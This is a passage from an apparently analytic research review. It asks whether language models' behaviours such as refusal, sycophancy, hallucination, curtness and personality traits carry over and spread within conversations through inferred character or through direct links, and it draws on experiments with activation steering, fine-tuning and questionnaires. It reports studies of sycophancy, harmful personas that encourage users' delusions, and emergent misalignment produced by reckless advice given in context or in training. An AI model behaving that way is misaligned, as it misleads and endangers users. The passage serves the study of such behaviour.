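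The first term depends only on A, and the second depends only on C. Suppose a curt reply raises the probability of the rude character by 0.2, and a dismissive reply raises it by 0.4. Suppose also that the rude character's probability of refusing further help is higher by 0.5, and its probability of blaming the user (D) is higher by 0.3.

| Earlier reply | Effect on refusing help (C) | Effect on blaming the user (D) |
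| --- | --- | --- |
| Curt (A) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Dismissive (B) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

Dismissiveness is twice as much evidence as curtness, so it has twice the effect on everything else. It follows that

S(A, C) × S(B, D) = S(A, D) × S(B, C)

and both sides equal 0.012 here. A table with this property has rank one. Links in a network can be specific to a pair of behaviors, which generally breaks the rule. If curtness had its own link to blaming the user that raised the 0.06 to 0.15, the right side would be 0.030.

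Some networks pass anyway. In *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2008) work out when this happens for covariances between normally distributed variables. In a network with undirected links, the rule holds for any link strengths if removing one node cuts every path from the two sources to the two targets. That node may be one of the sources or targets. The result also applies to spillover in a linear network that has settled, because forcing a behavior to 1 only rescales its row of covariances.

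Consider a chain A–B–C–D in which every link is again 0.5. These are the settled effects of keeping one behavior at 1:

| Behavior kept at 1 | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | | 0.50 |

With A and B as sources and C and D as targets, both products are 0.17, because any effect on C or D has to pass through B. With A and C as sources and B and D as targets, the products are 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.38 and 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.17. An experimenter therefore has to try several groupings. If every pair in a network has an equal link, the two products are equal in every grouping, because such a network is equivalent to a single trait.

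The test also needs a lot of data. If the behavior occurs about 20% of the time, an experimenter needs roughly 3,200 conversations with each kind of opening to estimate a spillover of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01.

### A test from epidemiology, and the escape from it

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) turned the same rule into a formal test for questionnaires. The paper calls a factor model "structural" if outside causes affect the items only through the latent variable and the items themselves affect nothing else. Any outside variable's associations with the items must then be proportional to the items' loadings. If a treatment raises one item by 0.4 and that item has a loading of 0.8, the treatment must raise an item with a loading of 0.6 by 0.3.

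They applied the test to the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale, which had passed the usual checks for a single factor, using data on deaths over the following four years among about 12,000 people. Agreement with four of the items was associated with a 15–28% lower risk of death. For the fifth item, which asks whether people would live the same life again with hardly any changes, the difference was only 2%. The test statistic should average about 4 if the model is structural, but it was 57.25, so a single latent life satisfaction cannot account for these associations.

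For a language model, the outside variable would be the kind of first reply (neutral, curt or dismissive), and later behaviors would replace the items. One version of the test doesn't require estimates of the loadings if the outside variable has at least three values. With three kinds of first reply and two later behaviors, it checks whether the products given above are equal.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that rejection does not reveal the correct causal structure. There may be several latent variables, or the items may have effects of their own. Passing the test does not prove a latent cause either, because the condition can hold even when the items influence one another.

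The obvious way to defend character inference is to add dimensions. If characters differ in *k* independent ways, each spillover is a sum of *k* products, and the simple rule no longer has to hold. A similar rule applies to larger tables, but detecting a violation takes at least *k* + 1 earlier behaviors and *k* + 1 different later ones. The 4 to 19 dimensions that Lu and colleagues found among roles would require between 10 and 40 behaviors.

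A character account with one dimension makes a strong prediction about every pair of behaviors, but each added dimension weakens that prediction. If the number of dimensions has to grow with the number of behaviors tested, the characters only record the spillovers and no longer explain them. A few dimensions that correctly predict the effects of behaviors left out of the original estimate would be good evidence for character inference.

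### Changing the order

In the simplest form of character inference, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. A curt reply followed by a dismissive one must be as common as the reverse, so spillover should be the same in both directions after adjusting for how common each behavior is. An Ising network makes a similar prediction because its links are symmetric, but influence that runs only from earlier replies to later ones need not be symmetric. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover in one direction predicted spillover in the other fairly well under reinforcement learning (correlation 0.56) and poorly under fine-tuning (0.18), though they measured the effects of training rather than of earlier replies.

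The order of pushes can matter a great deal in a network with more than one stable state. For example, the large, strongly linked network from the section on correlations can settle at 0.86 or −0.86. Suppose we run it twice, each time starting exactly balanced at zero. In the first run, we apply a positive push until the network settles, then an equal negative push, which we then remove. In the second run, we apply the negative push first and the positive push second.

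| Size of each push | Final state, positive push first | Final state, negative push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| 0.25 | −0.86 | 0.86 |

When the pushes are weak, the first one determines the network's final state, because it tips the network into a state that the second is too weak to reverse. Reversing that state takes a push of about 0.21, so when the pushes are strong, the last one determines the final state.

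Real models are sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to personality. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models predict the next symbol in random sequences of zeros and ones, for which an exact Bayesian forecast can be calculated. After 256 symbols, the models' forecasts were very close to the Bayesian ones, with an average error of 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. But rearranging the same evidence could change a forecast. The researchers traced this to how models encode each token's position.

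They also prove that the average error limits how much order can matter. An error of 0.020 bits still allows a typical difference of up to about 17 percentage points between two orderings of the same zeros and ones, so nearly perfect inference can still show a moderate order effect.

A control in which order is irrelevant helps to calibrate the test. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour (2026)* shuffled the earlier trials of psychology experiments 50 times and measured how much a model's predictions varied. Predictions from models fine-tuned on human choices hardly changed when the task was to judge which of three objects was the odd one out, where order carried no information, but they did change in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. An experimenter could likewise shuffle facts whose order is irrelevant and check whether shuffling warm and cold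 replies has a larger effect.

A preference for recent text favors the last push whether the pushes are weak or strong. If the first push won when the pushes were weak and the last won when they were strong, that would be stronger evidence for a network than an order effect alone. It would still be only suggestive, because a model can interpret later evidence in light of earlier evidence, as people do when they take a warm person's curt remark as a joke. Sudden change is weaker evidence, because the equation of Bigelow and colleagues contains no network but also predicts that a slight change in steering or in the number of examples can flip a model's behavior.

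### Holding the character direction fixed

All the tests so far change only the text. For a language model, forcing a reply works much like observing it, so a latent model with enough dimensions can always match the probabilities these tests compare. The tests can refute a particular chain or the inference of a single trait, but not every version of either account. Changing the activations directly allows a stronger test. If a curt reply has its influence through an estimate of character, holding that estimate fixed should stop the influence.

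Lu and colleagues developed a partial version called activation capping. It raises a model's activations to a threshold whenever they fall below it on the dimension that separates the default assistant from other roles. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In case studies that replayed conversations with the same user messages, the capped model no longer encouraged a user's delusions.

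The harmful replies came mainly from the assigned personas, not from the model's own earlier replies, so the experiment did not test spillover. Capping also limits activations on only one side of the threshold, so they can still vary above it. The remaining harmful replies could have come through other dimensions. In a related experiment by Lu and colleagues, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

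Beckmann and Butlin came closer to the required test. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the stored keys and values for the assistant's past replies, moving them about 15% along the same dimension. They asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. On twelve further questions, the average score for the drifted character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0–9 scale.

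In a second experiment, the model's position on this dimension while it read the user's messages hardly depended on which character had been replying. The model apparently recovers the character partly from what it stored for its own earlier replies, rather than maintaining it through the user's turn. These preliminary results, from one model and one conversation, show that stored character activations can change later replies. They do not show that the earlier replies had their influence this way, because moving activations toward the assistant might make a model call itself a language model in either case.

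A full test would run the same conversation in two versions, one with a curt first reply and one with a neutral first reply. The experimenter would record the activations along the known character directions in the neutral version, impose those values on the curt version, and measure all the spillovers again. Imposing values along random directions would control for damage to the model. This control matters because steering one concept can disturb another, as it did with sadness and anger.

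If curtness still made dismissive replies more likely but no longer affected anything else, that would be the best available evidence for a direct link. If every spillover shrank by the same proportion, the chosen directions probably captured only part of the character estimate. If all the spillovers disappeared while the random directions had no effect, earlier behaviors would be affecting later ones through a shared internal state. That would rule out a network of separate links between pairs of behaviors, but not a network with equal links, in which the shared state could simply be a running count of earlier behaviors.

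## Persistence of a behavior within a conversation

Most of the tests in the previous section need at least two behaviors, but carryover can be tested with only one. Carryover occurs when, for example, a model that refuses a request becomes more likely to refuse the next. Simhi and colleagues measured how long refusal, sycophancy and hallucination persist in a conversation. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it did not match the reference answer to a factual question.

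The researchers tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and ran part of the study on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each behavior had two sets of questions. The refusal sets contained requests that a model might decline. In the sycophancy sets, the user either gave the right answer to a quiz question but doubted it, or gave a wrong answer and claimed expertise. For each model and set, the researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. A program labeled the replies by matching words and phrases, and it mislabeled 6.5% of the 900 replies that were checked by hand.

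### Refusal as a two-state chain

Simhi and colleagues treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The two states are "behavior present" and "behavior absent". On SORRY-Bench, one of the refusal sets, the open models on average refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, a difference of 57 percentage points.

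The paper's measure of persistence is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, these probabilities would be the overall rates of refusing and answering, which add up to 1. The excess over 1 is the 57-point difference that the previous reply makes, because 0.90 − (1 − 0.67) = 0.57.

The two probabilities lie on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 transition matrix, so their sum is the matrix's trace. The trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain vectors. One eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1, because each row of probabilities adds up to 1. The other is therefore the trace minus 1, or 0.57, and the effect of the starting state is multiplied by 0.57 at each turn.

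| Turns later | Chance of refusal after a refusal | Chance of refusal after an answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.57² = 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.57³ = 0.19 |

Both columns approach 0.77, the long-run rate of refusal in this chain.

In real conversations, a reply's influence lasts somewhat longer than the chain allows. Simhi and colleagues compared runs of two or three refusals with runs that were identical except that the oldest reply was an answer. The oldest reply still affected the model's next reply, though much less than the most recent one did.

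Refusal was the most persistent of the three behaviors and hallucination the least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on hallucination and sycophancy, roughly similar to those of the open models. The researchers did not test these two models on refusal because the companies' own filters interfere with the requests involved.

The paper also links persistence to the gap between two regions of a model's activations, one for replies that show a behavior and one for replies that don't. For each behavior, the researchers averaged the activations over each group of replies and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67 degrees for refusal but only 6–14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", in which a wide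 gap between the two regions keeps the model in its current region.

The 18 points cluster by behavior, so the correlation largely reflects the fact that refusal has both the widest angle and the highest trace. A trapped model should also move only part of the way across the gap when its behavior changes. On SORRY-Bench, where persistence was strong, models moved 94% of the way on average, compared with 48–71% for hallucination, where persistence was weak.

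### Similar questions as a rival explanation

To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other. They started with a random question and repeatedly added the most similar one that remained. This makes persistence harder to measure, because a model that refuses one request about making weapons will probably refuse the next one too, even if it can't see its first reply.

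An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on some topics and 20% on others, the two kinds of request are equally common, and neighboring requests always share a topic. Even if no reply influences any other, the model refuses after 77% of refusals and answers after 72% of answers, which add up to a trace of 1.49. The earlier reply predicts the later one only because it reveals the topic. If we shuffle the requests, the trace falls to 1.

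When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. The angles between the two regions hardly changed, so a wide angle isn't enough to keep a model in a behavior. They interpret the drop as evidence that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but we would also expect it if much of the original persistence came from the similarity of the questions.

In a further check, the researchers reduced the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones would recur in different conversations. They then compared Llama's replies to the same question after a reply that showed the behavior and after one that did not. The table gives the trace in each version of the study.

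| Behavior and question set | Similar neighbors | Shuffled | Same question (Llama only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but doubtful | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

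A preceding refusal raised the chance of refusing by 17 points on one set and 5 on the other when the question was held fixed, compared with nearly 60 when it was not. The first two columns are averages over three models, so the comparison with Llama is rough. But the models' traces for refusal had a standard deviation of only 0.11–0.13, so Llama alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the persistence of refusal probably came from the questions. The persistence of sycophancy shrank much less when the question was held fixed.

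Even the remaining effect may not come from the model's own reply. A model that has just refused has usually received a more harmful request, which stays in the context and may lead to further refusals by making the user look suspicious. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not strictly demonstrate causality.

### Assigning the history

The remedy is to keep the user's messages the same and randomly assign whether the model's earlier replies show the behavior, as in the comparison of curt and neutral first replies described above.

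Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study arithmetic errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier replies and controlled how many contained errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

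Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the proportion of earlier errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It also occurred in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but got worse as the researchers added errors. This is carryover in the strict sense, since neither a hard question nor the length of the conversation can explain it.

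Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to give the right answer rather than the most likely continuation of the text.

Reasoning does not always protect a model from the influence of earlier mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with either no earlier attempt or one or two wrong attempts in the context. They instructed the models to check each attempt before solving the problem. Wrong attempts typically lowered accuracy by 10–20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong attempt reduced GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 and Gemini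 3 Pro lost much less, at most about six points on any of the four competition sets. Telling the open models explicitly that an attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

The wrong attempts came from a few strong open models, so most of the models tested were reading another model's work. They also seem to have reused its content. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that solutions written after a model saw a wrong attempt were closer in structure to that attempt than solutions to the same puzzle written without it.

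These two kinds of carryover have different implications for a theory of traits. When a model follows a bad line of reasoning on the same problem, it reuses an earlier idea. In the running-total task, each turn requires a new addition and an earlier wrong total provides no method to copy, so the carryover is more like a habit of making mistakes.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 48 mathematics problems, each revealed piece by piece over a conversation. The model saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. Keeping its own replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success on the final question from 90% to 69%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The whole conversation was also longer, so these figures alone cannot separate the effect of the replies' content from the effect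 of length.

Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. At the earlier turns, it had correctly replied that it needed more information. At the last turn, when it had everything it needed, it gave an answer if those replies were left out of the context, but tended to give the same reply again if they were included.

Earlier replies can also help. When Li and colleagues replaced a model's replies with "Acknowledged", the average score rose slightly, but the effect varied widely. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling functions but fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, perhaps because the final program builds on earlier drafts. Four of the five models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15. On tasks scored as pass or fail, 51% of the conversations that had failed passed after the replacement, and 15% of those that had passed failed. A model may perform worse without its earlier replies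 because it needed the information in them, so such results alone do not measure how much a behavior carries over.

Models carry over style as well as errors from their earlier replies. Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries and found that new replies became about 25% shorter. Imitation may be enough to explain this. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models working through long tasks treat their own previous replies as examples to follow. In identical situations, a longer context made the models' actions more imitative.

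Evidence from assigned histories is mixed on whether refusal persists. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that the effect of having just refused a request differed between model families. However, having answered a harmless question earlier lowered compliance with the same final request in all nine models tested, so a model can become less compliant without having refused anything before.

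### Questionnaires with earlier answers in view

A questionnaire is convenient for studying persistence because researchers can ask each item in a fresh chat or keep the earlier answers in the context. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using a 120-item Big Five questionnaire and seven models, all now old. They gave each model the questionnaire three times, varying details such as the wording of the answer options, and counted how many items received the same score all three times.

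When the answer options were reworded, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical answers to 11.67% of the items in fresh chats and to 70% when it could see its earlier answers. GPT-4-Turbo's share rose from 69% to 93%, but Llama-3.1-405B's fell from 62% to 37%. In a separate test, the share for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 64% to 14%. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried to match its earlier answers and sometimes tried to guess what pattern the user expected, so its strategy changed from run to run.

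Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested open models with questionnaires on the Big Five and three antisocial traits. Their framework, PERSIST, measures how much a model's answer to the same item varies over up to 250 runs. Keeping earlier answers in context reduced this variation in the four models with more than 50 billion parameters but greatly increased it in the 19 smaller ones.

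They also asked the items in 250 random orders, with the earlier answers in view and the randomness of word choice turned off. A different order could change an answer only through the context, so each order acts as a kind of randomly assigned history. Answers changed, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. But shuffling changes both the earlier questions and the earlier answers, so it does not show which of them mattered.

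Both studies measured agreement between runs, meaning whether a model gives the same answer to the same item each time. A trait requires agreement among items, so that a model that likes parties also likes people. One kind of agreement can exist without the other.

| How the model answers | Same item in two runs | Two items in one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses 4 with probability 0.6, separately for each item | 52% agree | 52% agree |
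| Chooses the first answer this way, then repeats it | 52% agree | 100% agree |
| Always gives 4 to five of the items and 2 to the other five | 100% agree | 44% agree |

In the middle row, answers influence each other as strongly as possible, yet agreement between runs is no higher than in the row above. Answers within each run are consistent, but they may be high in one run and low in another. The rise from 11.67% to 70% therefore does not show that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers formed a more coherent trait.

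Sandhan and colleagues separately examined agreement among items, using 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say." When models could see their earlier answers, they usually answered the similar pairs alike but often failed to give opposite answers to the opposite pairs. Repeating the previous answer, a form of response bias, would produce the same pattern.

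In another experiment, the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the context with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the models normally chose only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C for 30–35 items, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for every item. The inserted answers clearly caused the change. But because they were the same for every item, regardless of its trait or keying, the result shows that the models carried over an option rather than a personality.

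### What persistence implies for the two accounts

If carelessness were fixed in a model's weights, the model would make as many errors after a correct history as after an incorrect one, so fixed carelessness cannot explain the running-total experiment. The latent-trait account can explain carryover only if the trait depends on the context, as in character inference. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as drifting toward "a personality that makes errors".

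In the network account, a behavior carries over because it has a link to its own later occurrences. In the earlier example of parties and people, each component kept 60% of its distance from rest each week, even without a link to the other. An error that makes another error more likely works the same way.

The size of the effect does not favor either explanation. If the warm and cold characters are equally likely at the start, the chance of a warm act is 0.68 after a warm act and 0.32 after a cold one. Counting transitions as Simhi and colleagues did would then give a trace of 1.36, even though no act directly influences another. A direct link between acts that raised the chance of a warm act from 0.32 to 0.68 would give the same trace.

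The rate at which carryover fades looks like a more promising test. If each reply depends only on the one before, a difference of 0.36 after one turn shrinks to 0.13 after two and 0.05 after three. If the model infers one of two fixed characters and gives every act equal weight, the difference stays at 0.36, because an early act is as good a clue to the character as a recent one.

Neither pattern fits all the evidence. In the conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied, the most recent reply mattered most. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, the effect on the final score was almost unrelated to how far back that reply was (correlation −0.005), though they measured task performance. Both accounts can also accommodate either result, because a model that infers a character may give less weight to old evidence, and a network may have links from every earlier reply, since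 all of them remain in the context. Persistence of a single behavior is therefore compatible with both accounts and with simple imitation.

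## Spread from one behavior to others

Spillover is better evidence about traits than carryover is. Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits in language models, including narcissism, agreeableness, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They raised each trait in turn and measured how much the other 23 changed.

### A table of 24 traits

Two of the four methods, system prompts and eight sample answers, work through the context. The other two, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, change the weights. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (the version before assistant training), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only the two Qwen models received the sample answers.

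Another model scored answers on a scale from 0 to 100, using at least 100 test questions per trait. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, which makes a rise from 90 to 95 count for more than a rise from 50 to 55, and divided by each trait's standard deviation. To keep the tests separate, they also scored every sample answer on the other traits' scales and replaced questions that brought out several traits at once.

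The researchers did each run only once and left out 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait had hardly risen. In-context examples barely raised six of the 24 traits on Qwen3.5-9B and two on the base model. The six include agreeableness and caring about the user, perhaps because a trained assistant has little room to become more agreeable.

In the median run, the other traits changed on average 0.27 times as much as the target trait. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, so eight examples in the context changed other traits about as much, relative to the target, as training did. However, the ratio ignores the direction of each change, so it also counts random variation as spillover. In a control that covered only training, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data meant to teach no particular trait, and its traits still changed about half as much as in typical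 spillover.

The table lists their main results. Apart from the first row, the numbers are rank correlations across pairs of traits.

| Measurement | Result | Context or training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in other traits relative to the target | 0.27 | Both |
| Same method on different models: system prompts | 0.83 | Context |
| Same method on different models: in-context examples | 0.54 | Context |
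| Same method on different models: fine-tuning | 0.71 | Training |
| Same method on different models: reinforcement learning | 0.63 | Training |
| In-context examples compared with fine-tuning, base model | 0.67 | One against the other |
| In-context examples compared with fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.16 | One against the other |
| Match with human trait correlations | 0.32 | Training (fine-tuning) |
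| Symmetry (A's effect on B against B's effect on A) | 0.18 | Training (fine-tuning) |
| Symmetry (A's effect on B against B's effect on A) | 0.56 | Training (reinforcement learning) |
| Prediction from general drift | 0.58 | Training (fine-tuning) |

Each cell was run once, so the effect of any single trait on another could be partly due to chance. The correlations are more reliable because each draws on hundreds of cells and because random error would usually lower a correlation.

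### Reading the table against both accounts

Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating each altered model as if it were a person. This analysis pooled context and training. Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

- narcissism, claiming superintelligence, taking risks and seeking power
- agreeableness and caring about the user, as opposed to punitiveness
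- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The same factors appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. We would expect this if models represent characters along a few dimensions, but a network with three tight clusters would also produce three factors, as Borsboom pointed out for symptoms. The half that the factors don't explain also doesn't show that pairs of traits have their own links. Part of it must come from each run's direct effect on its target, which was about four times the typical spillover and mostly specific to one trait.

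Evidence from activations gives less support to the idea that a few shared dimensions underlie the traits. Using an earlier set of traits, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 24 traits and recorded how its activations shifted on neutral prompts. All 24 shifts pointed partly in the same direction. After they removed this shared component, traits that had opposed each other in behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioral factors in that earlier data, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

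The match with human personality is modest. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of which traits go together in people and asked it to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.32 overall and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence, while the three models' patterns correlated with each other at 0.69. Some predictions were far off. For example, fine-tuning on cooperation lowered agreeableness by 0.52 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, both contrary to the prediction. Both accounts imply some match with people, since the models learned from human writing.

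The asymmetry under fine-tuning seems to support a network with one-way links. For example, raising honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while raising narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. The simplest form of character inference, in which the order of evidence does not matter, does not easily explain this difference.

Drift, meaning change that occurs whatever trait the training targets, can by itself make the measured effects between two traits asymmetric. On average, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.72. Suppose another trait does not drift, and each of the two raises the other by 0.10 apart from drift. We would measure an effect of 0.82 on claims of sentience and only 0.10 in the other direction, even though the two traits influence each other equally.

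Drift predicted fine-tuning spillover at 0.58, much better than human psychology did. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was toward the base model, and the average drift in each trait correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo part of the assistant training. Fine-tuning would then be a common cause of many changes, and no trait would need to influence another.

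Both accounts have trouble explaining the difference between methods. If a model uses examples only as evidence about a character, eight examples in the context and 50 in training should shift it toward similar characters. The two methods had similar effects in the base model (0.67) but not in the assistant (0.16). Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model points in the right direction but doesn't explain this dependence on method. A network with fixed links has the same problem, because raising a given node should have the same effects whichever method is used. Defenders of either account can reply that fine-tuning also changes the weights, and with them the links or the starting estimate. Part of the gap may also come from the assistant drifting toward the base model, since the base model has no assistant training to undo.

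The study's evidence about influence within a conversation is fairly thin, consisting of one run per trait with eight examples on two versions of one model. It shows that spillover occurs and that the pattern partly carries over from one version to the other. The symmetry and drift figures that might have distinguished between the accounts come from training.

### One level of recklessness for every topic?

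Another training study allows a sharper test of a single trait. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer whenever its level of recklessness, *θ*, plus some normally distributed noise passes a threshold. The rates of unsafe answers about medicine and about do-it-yourself repairs are then

medicine = Φ(*a* + *bθ*) and repairs = Φ(*c* + *dθ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. The probit transformation undoes Φ, so both transformed rates are straight-line functions of *θ*, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope *d*/*b*. Any change that acts only through *θ* moves the model along that line. This is the proportionality condition of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt in another form.

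Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and then tested them on others. When they trained all the layers of the models (the successive stages of computation), a straight line fitted the results well for each of the 14 pairs of topics in their main comparison. For medicine and repairs, the line explained 97% of the variance across models and settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line.

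Training different layers gave different lines. For unsafe answers about medicine and repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose 16% of a model's answers about repairs are unsafe, and further training raises its rate of unsafe answers about medicine from 50% to 84%. The rate for repairs would rise to 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of topics, so a single level of recklessness cannot account for the results. For sycophancy, the two lines were nearly the same, which is compatible with a single trait but does not prove one.

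These experiments follow one kind of behavior across topics, so they are closer to carryover than to spillover between traits. Research on emergent misalignment covers a wider range of behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how similar test prompts were to the training prompts. In models trained on insecure code, misalignment depended on this similarity, and differences in how open-ended the prompts were could not fully explain the effect. A character that was equally malicious everywhere would not produce this pattern, but one that behaves worse in some settings than in others could.

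Nadaf found that training on a fixed amount of bad advice divided among four subjects produced more broad misalignment than merging separately trained models or adding variety alone would explain. This fits character inference, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one. It also fits a network in which several active nodes help activate the same neighbor.

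*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers. The paper describes its analysis of activations as correlational, so the analysis does not show that a representation of character caused the effect.

### Steering one trait and measuring the others

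Steering changes a model's behavior without training it or giving it examples. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) made a direction for each Big Five trait by comparing a model's activations on 500 statements expressing the trait with those on 500 expressing its opposite. They steered 13 models toward and away from each trait at ten strengths, from zero to the strongest setting that still gave fluent text. At each strength, the models answered questions about what they would do in everyday situations, and the researchers measured all five traits.

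The other traits moved too. Blas and colleagues summarize this in a "leakage" score, which was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B, for example. They describe it as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but they calculated it from correlations, so it measures how consistently those traits rose or fell with the target, not how far they moved. A trait that rose in a straight line from 3.0 to only 3.1 would contribute the maximum. The score also includes only the cases in which trait scores changed in a roughly straight line, which were 96% of cases for the steered traits and 56% for the others.

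Blas and colleagues then compared the directions of these effects with a standard finding about people, the Big Two model, in which conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. They counted a match only if the signs were right for both traits in a pair, steered in both directions. Matches occurred in 46% of the cases they could assess, much more than the 6% or so expected if the four signs were independent and random. But no model matched the whole pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness went together in ten of the 13 models, while neuroticism and conscientiousness opposed each other as expected in only one.

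An account of character with one broad dimension of good behavior would have predicted the second result as strongly as the first. A network can fit both results by having one link and not the other, but the experiment doesn't show that links were involved. The direction for agreeableness may already contain some conscientiousness, just as the direction for sadness may have contained some anger.

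### The same harmful answers as examples and as documents

Afonin and colleagues (2026) showed that narrow examples of bad behavior in the context can also cause emergent misalignment, making a model misaligned on unrelated questions without any change to its weights. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. Their explanation leaves open what counts as following the context, since a model can treat a text as an example to continue or as a source to consult.

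Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by using the same text in both ways. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports. In one version, the advice appeared as answers to a series of questions, with the next answer left open. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents, without the questions. The model then answered 64 questions, many about unrelated matters such as philosophy or its wishes. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight pieces of advice for each topic.

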